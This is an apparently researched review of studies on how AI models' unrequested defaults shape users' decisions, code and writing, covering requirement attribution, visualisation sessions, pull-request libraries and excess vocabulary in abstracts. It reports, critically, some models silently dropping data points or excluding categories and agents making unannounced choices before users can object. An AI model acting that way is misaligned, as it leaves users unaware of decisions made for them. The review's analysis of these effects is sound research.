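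These results show whether the summaries changed people's choices, but only for strongly worded summaries of ordinary products. The researchers acknowledge that real summaries are usually more measured. Participants also had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary friend, so they had less reason to check anything. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find that few studies of people's reliance on AI observe consequential decisions, and that most measure willingness or reported use instead.

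Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Govers and others, in which people who read AI summaries of social media threads wrongly perceived polarised discussions as balanced. A summary that favours neither side can apparently still mislead if it gives both sides equal space when the commenters were sharply divided.

### Whether people know what influenced them

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants strongly preferred the reviews, and ranked the summary above them only 15.6 percent of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so its results are exploratory.

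The researchers then compared each ranking with the changes in that participant's ratings. In about two thirds of cases, the participant ranked higher the source that had changed their rating more. In another 28 percent, the summary had changed the rating more, but the participant ranked the reviews higher. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

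The paper also states that the summary was the stronger influence in 27 to 28 percent of cases overall. That nearly equals the share of mistakes, which would mean people almost never correctly credited the summary. The real share was probably higher, up to about 39 percent if the other figures are right.

The mismatch is weaker evidence of unawareness than it first appears, because participants judged how helpful each source was, not how much it influenced them. They also had to rank the three sources, so they may have found a summary useful even if they ranked it last.

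The measure of influence is biased toward whichever source participants read first. Suppose a participant reads a negative summary, lowers the camera's rating from 4 to 2, then reads four bad reviews and leaves it at 2. By this measure, all the influence came from the summary. Yet the reviews might have lowered the rating just as far on their own, and the participant may have kept the 2 only because the reviews confirmed it. It would then be fair to say the reviews were more helpful in the decision.

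A simpler result from the same experiment may be better evidence about awareness. An optional question asked whether participants had all the information they needed. When the summary and reviews agreed, 89.3 percent of the answers indicated that they did, compared with 80.6 percent when the two conflicted. The same camera appeared with entirely favourable information in some cases and entirely unfavourable information in others, and both counted as agreement. Some participants did ask to see reviews of the opposite kind. Conflicting sources give readers a reason to look further, but a person who receives a single answer from a model has no second source to compare it with.

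Asking people to explain their decision doesn't reliably solve this problem. In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists ask someone to choose between two similar options, such as photographs of two faces, and then secretly hand over the one the person rejected. Many people don't notice the swap, and then give reasons for a choice they never made. The setting is artificial because the experimenter deceives people about something that usually matters little to them. People would be far more likely to notice if their favourite festival changed from Diwali to Christmas, as Agarwal's participants evidently did when they kept typing instead of accepting the suggestion.

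Choice blindness is directly relevant to awareness, and it also shows why endorsement is hard to measure. A developer who gives good reasons for password login may have considered the alternatives, or may have thought of the reasons after the agent supplied it. Neither Agarwal's experiment nor Wang's can distinguish these two cases, because neither showed people the alternative to what they had accepted and asked which they preferred. For the Diwali essays, such a test would give each writer two unlabeled versions, one with the model's phrasing and one with the missing ritual detail restored, and ask which they would rather put their name to.

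## Recorded sessions: who supplied the details and what users noticed

People cannot always say afterwards which parts of a decision were theirs, but a session log records who mentioned each detail first. Unlike a randomised experiment, the log cannot show what the user would have ended up with otherwise.

### Tracing a requirement to a speaker

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a program that estimates how much each side contributed to a conversation's goals. CoTrace represents a goal as an outcome and a set of requirements. In one example, the outcome is an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, the afternoon plan is a narrower goal within it, and a rest stop after lunch is a requirement.

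Language models do the reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini splits each message into small actions, such as requesting a change or supplying code, and labels each one as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. GPT-5.2 then extracts the requirements, records which action created each one, and scores how strongly earlier actions led to it. An action that creates or changes a requirement scores 4 or 5, and one that only prompts it scores 1 to 3. The contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ (shaping or executing) is

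M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the score of action a and the sum covers p's actions in that role. Adding these up over all the requirements gives each speaker's share of the shaping and of the execution.

Suppose a developer asks for user authentication and the model replies that sessions must expire after 24 hours. The reply created the requirement, so it scores 5. The developer's request only prompted it and might score 2. If the reply counts as shaping, the model has 5 of the 7 shaping points for this requirement, or 71 percent. If the reply counts as execution because it came with the finished code, the developer has 100 percent of the shaping points, even though the model chose the 24-hour limit.

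### What 638 conversations contain

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 English conversations from ShareChat, a public collection of chats with assistants from OpenAI, Google and other companies. The conversations were about writing (293), programming (177), data analysis (92) and planning (76). Depending on the task, models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the shaping contribution and 96 to 99 percent of the execution contribution. Their share of the shaping was smallest for the overall goal, larger for sub-tasks and largest for individual requirements. Models mostly introduced technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness, while users more often stated broad aims.

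The models' share is larger if we simply count who created each requirement. In ShareChat, models created 33 percent of the requirements in academic writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis. The way CoTrace labels actions may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues observe that assistants often introduce requirements while providing or describing their work, and the judging model may well label such actions as execution. Users also get shaping points for requests that only prompted a requirement. The share of requirements is the more useful figure for finding out who supplied the details.

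Both figures depend on models' judgments. One of the researchers checked samples and accepted 92 to 97 percent of the extracted goals, requirements and influence labels. This check could catch wrong entries but not requirements that CoTrace had missed. Six of the nine faulty influence labels identified the wrong speaker. In some of these, the user had given a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirements, but GPT-5.2 attributed them to the user. Models apply defaults in just this situation, so such errors would understate the model's part.

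The researchers also added random errors to the judgements. Even at an error rate of 30 percent, the models' share of shaping moved by less than one percentage point, but a consistent bias toward crediting users would not average out as random errors do. The choice of judge can also change the results a lot. GPT-5.2 traced 37 percent of requirements to assistants' messages, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B traced 77 percent. The small model is probably the worse judge, since it split the conversations into about 2.7 times as many requirements, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely.

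Kim and colleagues also kept only conversations with at least eight messages and one main topic. This excludes sessions in which someone typed a single request and used the answer, where a default is most likely to go unchallenged. People who let others see their conversations may not be typical users, and the OpenAI logs come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

To see how users and assistants influence each other, one of the researchers sorted 60 requirements by hand, 30 created by users and 30 by assistants. Fourteen of the assistants' requirements filled in a broad goal or a preference that the user had only implied. Eleven of the users' requirements were refinements they requested after seeing a draft or other output from the assistant. Users do notice things in a draft and ask for changes, but what they ask for depends partly on which draft they got. For example, a developer who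 sees a password form may ask for a stronger password rule and never think of logging in through an emailed link.

### Choices that never reach a message

Kim and colleagues compared these chats with logs from CoGym-Real, in which people worked with agents that could use tools as well as write messages. The agents created a much smaller share of the requirements:

| Task | Created by the model in chats | Created by the agent |
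|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents act with more autonomy but take less initiative in shaping goals. This probably doesn't mean that agents decide fewer details, because an agent that writes a whole report has to decide more of them than a chatbot that answers a question about it.

This may be because CoTrace largely leaves out choices that an agent makes in a file without mentioning them. The paper's appendix limits goals to those "explicitly stated in the utterances". The researchers told GPT-5.2 to exclude content itself, implementation methods and one-off decisions, and to accept a condition only if someone framed it as mandatory. In the manual check, they counted requirements drawn from the content of the finished work as errors, and these made up 8 of the 13 faulty requirements.

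These rules make sense for a study of how people and models negotiate goals. But they don't count an agent as creating a requirement when it sets up PostgreSQL in a configuration file or puts a particular restaurant in an itinerary without comment. CoTrace would also leave out most of the defaults that prompt tests have found, such as an unneeded NumPy import or a lighthouse in a story. The agents' 5 percent therefore measures what they announced, and the true share of details they chose could be far higher.

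A simulation supports this reading. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant in 288 runs with the same tasks and tools. The assistant created 42.9 percent of the requirements in the half of the runs where it had to send a message before each tool call, and 24.5 percent in the half where it could act without one. When messages were optional, the assistant mostly used them to report what it had already done.

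Some of the increase may be real. An assistant that has to explain its plan may generate more conditions, and the user has more chances to respond. Conversations with compulsory messages did run longer (17.0 turns, compared with 13.7). Researchers would have to list the unrequested details in the finished files from both groups to separate a real increase from a change in what CoTrace can detect.

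If silence explains most of the difference, the low figure for agents means that users had fewer chances to learn that someone was making a choice. Even when an assistant announces a requirement, the user may not have a chance to object before the assistant acts on it. Across the simulations, assistants fully carried out 35.3 percent of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them.

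### Simulated users who are vague

In a further simulation, Kim and colleagues varied how the simulated user behaved. The ordinary user left 30.65 percent of the requirements to the assistant. A second user, instructed to be vague and uncertain, reveal one piece of information at a time and sometimes ask for suggestions, left 69.64 percent. A third, which steered the assistant with open questions and invitations to continue, left 51.47 percent. Each figure comes from 96 sessions.

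The design almost guarantees the direction of the result, because a user who withholds requirements will create fewer of them. The assistant's share could have risen to 69.64 percent without the assistant adding any extra requirements, if the vague user had stated about 81 percent fewer than the ordinary user.

The counting rules probably enlarge the effect. The researchers told the vague user to hedge, and under CoTrace's instructions, wishes phrased with "could" or "maybe" don't count as requirements. If a user says the login page could perhaps support Google accounts and the assistant replies that it must, CoTrace may credit the requirement to the assistant, although the idea came from the user.

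The overall rise of 39.0 points is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figures of 31.8 points for sessions with compulsory messages and 17.8 for those without. The overall rise can exceed both only if the two kinds of session are weighted differently before and after the change, or if the figures come from different calculations. A safer estimate is that vagueness raised the assistant's share by between 18 and 39 points.

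Even so, the assistants added details that nobody had hinted at. In one session, the simulated user suggested that two mathematical navigation problems "might be relevant" to a section on related research. The assistant decided, among other things, that the section must be a single narrative without subheadings. A real user who cared only about the two problems might have accepted that, but one following a journal's template might have needed subheadings.

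In the simulations, the number of requirements in a session had practically no correlation with the quality of the result. This number includes both the user's and the assistant's requirements, so the correlation doesn't test whether one set was better than the other.

### Ten people review their own conversations

The logs and simulations do not show what users noticed, so Kim and colleagues asked ten students to use a chatbot to plan a day out for their visiting parents. The students then reread the conversation and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they and the chatbot had each contributed to shaping the goal and to executing it. They repeated the ratings after exploring CoTrace's analysis of the same conversation.

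Nine of the ten participants reported that the analysis helped them notice something new. One was surprised at how much the chatbot was "making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Another, whose remark gave the paper its title, said "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". This participant had been partly unaware of the choices but was happy with them after finding out. That is close to endorsement, but the participant had not seen the alternatives the chatbot could have chosen.

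The paper's abstract reports that ratings moved by nearly 2 points and concludes that users systematically misjudge their own AI-assisted work. The separate ratings tell a more mixed story:

| Rating | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own part in execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's part in execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goal | +0.2 | 1.0 |
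| Chatbot's part in shaping the goal | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The large shift was in how participants rated their own part in execution. The two numbers in that row match, so nobody raised this rating. For the chatbot's part in shaping the goal, the increases across the ten people add up to 6 points and the decreases to 10. On average, participants gave the chatbot slightly less credit for setting goals after seeing the analysis. The study does not show that users underrate the model's part in setting goals.

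The meaning of the 1.8-point fall is less clear, because the survey explained "execution" with the example of "determining where to go or not to go". Where to go is one of the main details that users leave open when planning a day out. If participants answered the question as worded, they had realised that the chatbot chose many of the places, which would be good evidence that their awareness had been limited. But CoTrace uses "execution" to mean producing the output, and participants may have adopted that meaning after an hour with its charts. One participant complained that CoTrace gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's options.

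The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. CoTrace typically attributes most of the shaping to the user and nearly all the execution to the model, and all four average changes go in that direction. A comparison group given an altered analysis would have shown how much of the change came from the numbers alone.

The same students also planned a trip with another student. Several recalled that their human partner had objected to suggestions or checked what they meant, which led one student to reconsider the original goal. The chatbot mostly went ahead without objecting or checking. Part of this difference comes from the task, because the human partner was also going on the trip and had their own preferences.

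### Twenty novices and their charts

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) examined the finished work as well as the conversation. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 with no training in data analysis or design, and gave each a dataset about either films or cars. Each person used ChatGPT to complete three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best, and then wrote down three to five findings. This produced 60 sessions and 178 charts. Three of the researchers, all experienced in visualisation, read the sessions together and agreed on how to classify what the participants and ChatGPT did.

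Two participants who worked on the film data made line charts of budgets and box-office earnings over time. The charts looked almost the same but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one session and added them up in the other. If a dataset has 10 films from one year with an average budget of $50 million and 20 films from a later year with an average of $40 million, the average falls by 20 percent while the total rises from $500 million to $800 million.

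For an investor deciding on a single film, the average is more useful than the total. The total could suit someone studying the size of the industry, but the dataset contained only 709 films, so a year's total depends heavily on how many of that year's films it included. The researchers' preferred chart for this task uses the mean or the median. At least one of these two participants therefore probably got a misleading picture from ChatGPT's choice. The AI analysts that Bertran and colleagues tested had instructions about which quantity to estimate, but these participants gave ChatGPT none.

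Lee and colleagues report that participants were often unaware of such choices, but don't give a count. The conversations support this indirectly, since participants tried to verify the data or calculations only three times in 60 sessions, and ChatGPT justified a design choice only 13 times. One of the two participants with opposite trends told the researchers, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs", and wanted more justification, but was not among the three who checked. This participant probably didn't consider a line chart of two trends complicated.

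The researchers grouped the 60 sessions by how participants wrote their prompts. In the 23 "Delegator" sessions, the participant never specified a chart design or questioned the output. In the other 37, the "Decision-maker" sessions, the participant did at least one of the two.

| | Delegator (23 sessions) | Decision-maker (37 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Sessions that ended after one prompt | 65% | 8% |
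| Interpretations that ChatGPT volunteered, per response | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Inconsistent analysis choices, per response | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Unclear or faulty prompts, per prompt | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Unusable charts, per chart | 0 | 0.15 |

These types describe sessions rather than people, since six participants switched between them. When participants delegated, they left more of the analysis to ChatGPT, and its choices varied more between sessions. This agrees with the simulations of vague users and is better evidence in one respect, because real people wrote the prompts.

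Participants who made the decisions themselves did not reliably get better charts. Unusable charts appeared only in Decision-maker sessions, sometimes because the participant had asked for something impossible, such as a different colour for each of 700 items. The rate of design flaws was about the same in both groups. People may have written more prompts because their first chart was bad, so the table does not show that giving instructions caused the failures.

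Participants who noticed a problem often could not fix it. They tried 16 times to make a cluttered chart clearer, and 11 of the attempts failed. One participant complained that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". A user who keeps a default after an experience like that may not approve of it.

Eighteen of the 60 sessions ended after one prompt, and a typical session was shorter than Kim and colleagues' eight-message minimum. The two studies therefore cover different kinds of use. Users in the long ShareChat conversations had time to object and often did, while many of the novices accepted the first chart and wrote down their findings.

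The novices were mostly students with nothing at stake, and they worked on invented tasks for about an hour. Someone who had to defend a chart to a real investor might check it more carefully. Like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude made hidden choices when the researchers sent them the 60 opening prompts. Claude often left out data points without saying so. Gemini explained its choices more often than the other two, but it sometimes excluded film genres without giving a reason.

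### Feeling like the author, and remembering it later

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Fiona Draxler and others, reported two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, on whether people feel that AI-assisted text is their own. Participants did not consider themselves the owners of text that a model had written for them, yet they refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. Their sense of ownership grew with their influence over the text. A person's name on a document is therefore poor evidence that they believe they wrote it, let alone that they chose its details.

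In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked this feeling as people wrote. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 available in a side panel. Before each new prompt, participants rated their confidence that they could finish on their own and their trust in the model. Confidence generally fell and trust generally rose. People who lost confidence were more likely to ask the model to edit the essay directly, while those who lost confidence but then regained it asked for feedback more often.

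Participants whose confidence stayed stable felt more like the author at the end, and they had contributed more of the text. So people's sense of authorship can correspond to how much they wrote when they are asked about an essay as a whole. The study doesn't establish causation, because confident writers may need less help. The repeated ratings may also have made some people more careful, and about a fifth of participants found them distracting or became more mindful of their choices.

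People can feel like the author of an essay without knowing where its main idea came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember which ideas and sentences they produced with AI. In the study, 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They did each step with a chatbot for half of the items and alone for the other half. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered, they answered two questions: whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support.

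The researchers report how often people were right about the idea. The same estimates can also be expressed as how often people claimed the idea as their own:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Claimed the idea as their own |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 62.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 20.7% |

When people had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they were right about the idea's source only 37.7 percent of the time. Guessing would have made them right about 50 percent of the time, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the errors. They seem to have judged partly by the sentence in front of them, taking their own wording as a sign that the idea was theirs too. When the chatbot had written a sentence about a person's own idea, people attributed the idea to AI support more than a third of the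 time. Participants also overestimated how accurate they had been.

This matters for any study that asks users about a default after the fact. People in the experiment knew when they were using the chatbot, because they had to copy its text into the form, but a week later many no longer knew which ideas had come from it. A manager who asks a model for an angle on a report and then writes every sentence themselves is much like the people in the second row. The experiment probably overstates how much people would forget on larger projects, because participants produced 40 short ideas in a little over an hour and saw only the sentences when they answered. A developer who has spent a month maintaining a login system may well remember that the agent chose passwords, if they noticed the choice at the time.

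## Traces of model defaults in published code and text

Published code and text provide evidence of model defaults that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If models usually supply the same library or word when users don't specify one, that library or word should become more common in published work. But a library can also spread because developers already like it, which may be why models default to it too.

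### Libraries in agents' pull requests

Developers usually propose changes to a shared project in a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The requests came from the November 2025 snapshot of AIDev, a public dataset, and covered 1,832 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars each.

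The researchers counted a library only when the agent's change added the line that imports it. Agents imported at least one library in 29.5 percent of pull requests. Only 1.3 percent of pull requests added a new dependency, an outside library not previously listed in the project's configuration files.

| Language | Imported an outside library | Added a new dependency | Most imported outside libraries |
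|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 38.1% | 0.1% | React, Vitest, Zod |
| Python | 26.6% | 2.8% | pytest, Pydantic, CrewAI |
| Go | 3.2% | 0.2% | Testify, go-tree-sitter, Cobra |
| C# | 37.2% | 6.1% | Avalonia, xUnit, Dock |

The libraries that agents import follow the norms of each language. Agents mostly import web interface libraries in TypeScript and a mix of testing, AI and data tools in Python. In Go, which has a strong standard library, they seldom import anything from outside it.

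Twist and Zhang contrast the 3,988 different external libraries in their sample with the narrow range that models chose in prompt tests. In Twist's earlier tests, for example, every model imported NumPy in at least a quarter of the tasks whose reference solution didn't use it, but agents imported it in under 2 percent of the Python pull requests.

The variety of libraries probably comes more from the projects than from the agents, because agents generally use what a project already contains. Even an agent with one favourite library for each kind of job would import thousands of libraries if it kept to what 1,832 projects had already chosen. For every 17 pull requests that imported an outside library, only about one added a dependency, so agents were seldom free to choose a new library or seldom did so.

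When agents add a dependency, the most common ones are still well-known libraries. Of the 200 Python pull requests with new dependencies, 24 added Requests, 21 NumPy and 18 pandas. These additions are far less concentrated than the results of the prompt tests, but developers may have asked for some of the libraries by name, and the study did not examine their instructions.

The 1.3 percent may be too low. Only nine of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added dependencies, yet those nine added more than ten each on average, perhaps because the extraction program recognised complete new configuration files but missed single lines added to existing ones. Twist and Zhang checked 100 changes per language by hand, but acknowledge that fragments of files are hard to parse. Counting import lines also misses much of Jest's use, because Jest makes its functions available without an import.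 This may partly explain why Jest is absent from the top ten, although its absence and the place of its newer rival Vitest near the top also seem to match Claude Code's preference in Amplifying's tests.

Some of the agents' choices never reached the finished project. Maintainers merged 57 percent of the pull requests that added dependencies, compared with 73 percent of all pull requests. They may have rejected many of these for reasons other than the dependency, since a change that adds a library is often large.

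A request may also leave open which version of a library to use. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes. Agents picked a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46 percent of the time. The net security impact was −98 for agents' changes and +1,316 for people's. These are totals, so they partly depend on how many changes each group made.

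The sample of established projects leaves out the case in which defaults should matter most, where someone gives an agent a single request in an empty folder. The agent then uses its default stack, and the resulting project is unlikely to reach 100 stars.

### Shifts in languages, names and new tools

*Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, and most of that adoption happened between March and October 2025. Agents are therefore common enough to have shifted which tools developers use.

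In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes this to a "convenience loop" in which AI tools work more reliably in languages where the programmer declares what kind of value each variable holds, so developers come to prefer those languages. GitHub sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and offers no comparison group. Framework defaults could also explain much of the rise, because nearly every major framework for web interfaces now sets up new projects in TypeScript, as GitHub's *Octoverse* acknowledges. The models in the prompt tests also leaned towards Python, so their defaults would have worked against TypeScript's rise.

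*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared names in code from GitHub repositories created in September 2025. It separated repositories whose commit messages (developers' notes on each change) mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek from those whose messages did not. Repositories with a mention followed the naming style already common in their language more often. In Python, 80 percent of their function names joined words with underscores, compared with 73 percent in the other group. In TypeScript, 74 percent used capitals inside the name, as in "getUser", compared with 61 percent.

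Tamura and Tsugawa also measured how much naming styles differed between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, the average distance fell by about 20 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The repositories that mention AI are too few to explain this. They make up 4 percent of new Python repositories, so fewer than 8 percent of pairs include one. Even if the distance within each of those pairs had dropped from average to zero, the overall average would have fallen by less than 8 percent. Either many developers use AI without mentioning it, which is likely given the figures in *Agentic Much?*, or something else, perhaps automatic style checkers, is also making names more alike. In JavaScript, an earlier decline came well before ChatGPT, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the recent declines.

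There is less evidence on whether new tools now spread more slowly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to GitHub contributions from 2019 to 2024. They compared each American developer's work at times of heavier and lighter AI use, which removes fixed differences between developers. When AI wrote 30 percent of a developer's functions, the developer took up 2.2 percent more new libraries and 3.5 percent more new combinations of libraries than when AI wrote none.

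This is some evidence against the fear that AI confines developers to what they already know. But output also rose by 2.4 percent, so developers may have tried more libraries only because they wrote more code. An old library can also count as new because that developer had not used it before, so someone's first use of NumPy is not evidence about the prospects of a library released last month. The data end before most developers adopted agents, and the researchers caution that their design is not optimised for finding causes.

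Software purchases may also show traces of model defaults, since Amplifying found that Claude Code often writes custom code instead of adopting an outside product. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found no broad move away from bought software. Its share of US investment rose, and the commercial installations they tracked grew. But 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation had decided against at least one purchase because it could build the software with coding agents. The lower cost of building may explain these decisions better than an agent's habit does.

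### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Researchers who ask a model to polish an abstract don't normally ask for the word "delves", so if the model adds it and it stays in, the published abstract contains a model default. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for such words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted the method of excess-death studies, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected without one.

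For each word, the expected share of abstracts in 2024 is

E = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

where p is the share of that year's abstracts that contain the word. A word that rose from 4 to 5 percent between 2021 and 2022 should reach 7 percent in 2024. If it actually appears in 12 percent, the excess is 5 percentage points. The formula projects a falling word as level instead of letting it fall further, which makes the measured excess smaller.

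In abstracts from 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which implies that models helped with at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several words raises this minimum, because an abstract may contain one of the words but not another. The share with at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 points above expectation, and the share with at least one of ten common words was 13.4 points above. Kobak and colleagues average the two figures and conclude that models helped with at least 13.5 percent of that year's abstracts.

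The kinds of words that became more common make this evidence more convincing than the timing of the rise after ChatGPT's release would be alone. During the COVID pandemic, almost all the excess words were about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, almost all were style words such as "showcasing", whose rise a new disease would not explain. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had an excess above one point.

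Two of the same researchers have since worked on a method that gives an estimate instead of a minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million papers and projected word use from the years 2018 to 2022. If O is the observed share of papers with a marker word and β the share written with a model's help, then

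β ≥ (O − E) / (1 − E)

because at most all of the assisted papers contain the word. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts against an expected 33 percent. The simple gap is 17 points, but the formula gives at least 25 percent, since some assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. With a set of words so broad that nearly every assisted paper contains one, the minimum approaches the true share. By this method, models had helped with 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers in December 2025.

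The higher figure includes any paper in which a model edited at least one part. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68 percent for Discussion sections and 32 percent for Methods. Part of the increase from 13.5 percent comes from the new method and sample, which give an estimate of 31 percent for 2024 abstracts.

The estimate also depends on how people would have written without models. If 20 percent of papers were expected to lack every marker word and only 2 percent do, the formula gives 90 percent. But if changes in fashion alone would have cut the 20 percent to 10, the right answer is 80 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues think that changes in fashion are smaller and slower than those caused by direct editing, and their results broadly agree with surveys. Still, the projection runs three years past its data, and some authors may have picked up the words by reading other people's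 AI-edited papers.

Estimates for 2025 ranged from 28 percent for papers from the United Kingdom to 85 percent for those from South Korea. Kobak and colleagues earlier suggested that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. If so, part of the gap comes from how many defaults writers edit out. The pattern extends to Korean abstracts, for which *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) puts the minimum at 7.8 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2026.

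These counts show that models' stylistic habits appear in published papers on a large scale, but they don't show whether models also changed what the papers claim.

### From writing to speech

Unlike words in an abstract, which may have come straight from a model, words in conversation have to come from the speaker. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had rated as unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They used this control to estimate how use of the word would have changed without ChatGPT.

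In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In sports podcasts it fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date, the average change was close to zero. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it does not show whether speakers learned the words from ChatGPT or from people who had used it.

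A randomised experiment tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People also copy words from one another and have little reason to resist a word like "mug", so the result is better evidence that people don't notice the influence than that it affects choices they care about.

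### Separating defaults from popularity

Popular libraries appear more often in training text, so models are more likely to choose them, which can make them even more popular. There is evidence for parts of this loop. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models more often write working code in mainstream languages and frameworks, which gives developers a reason to stay with them. Popularity can also reinforce itself without AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites older research on JavaScript frameworks in which adoption depended heavily on how popular a framework already was. However, *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a field experiment with Python packages on GitHub, reports that the signs of popularity it tested had no impact on downloads, although a few packages with enormous totals make average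 downloads hard to compare.

The loop could put new tools at a greater disadvantage if developers stop discussing them in public, because models would have less to learn from. Malo and colleagues report that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026, down from 207,000 in its peak month in 2014. The decline began years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the fall since then. Malo and colleagues cite work by del Rio-Chanona and others that found a further drop relative to similar forums, which is much better evidence that ChatGPT caused some of the fall than a before-and-after comparison.

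The rise of "delves" is easier to attribute to language models than the use of NumPy, because the word was rare before models favoured it and its earlier popularity can't explain the rise. To identify a model's effect on library use, researchers need a change in access to models or in the model's default that the library's own success did not cause.

Some studies use events that changed access to AI assistants. According to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), Copilot launched in October 2021 with support for Python but not for R, another language for data work, so researchers can compare packages in the two languages. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a four-week ban on ChatGPT, following developers from eight weeks before it to four weeks after. Both designs measure the overall effect of having an assistant, so they don't separate the effect of its defaults from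 that of its speed and everything else it does.

A model update that switches a default would isolate more. In Ong and Vikati's tests, successive Claude models moved from Prisma to Drizzle for database access. Researchers could compare new projects built with the updated agent (A) and with an agent whose default stayed the same (B), before and after the update:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

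If Drizzle's share rises from 20 to 50 percent in the first group and from 20 to 35 percent in the second, the estimated effect is 15 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The other 15 points would have happened anyway under that assumption. An update can also coincide with other events. "Delve" started to become less common in podcasts around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o to free users, but people were also starting to mock the word as a sign of AI writing, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

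The company that runs an agent could avoid these problems by randomly assigning Prisma or Drizzle to new projects when the developer names neither. It could then measure the default's causal effect directly by counting how many projects still use each library six months later.

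## Trials of asking users or showing them the choices

An agent could ask the developer which login method to use, or choose passwords and mention the alternatives, instead of choosing passwords without saying so. Trials of these remedies also help show whether developers have a view on the details that defaults fill in. If developers who are asked often end up with another method, they had a view on that detail, but if nearly all of them answer "passwords", the default was only saving them time.

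A changed result does not quite prove that the user cared about the detail, because the order of the options can influence the answer. Most trials use a simulated user, a language model that is given the full requirements and answers questions based on them. The researchers decide beforehand which details matter, so these trials can show how often a model guesses those details wrong, but not how many details matter to real people.

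### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask if

p · L > c

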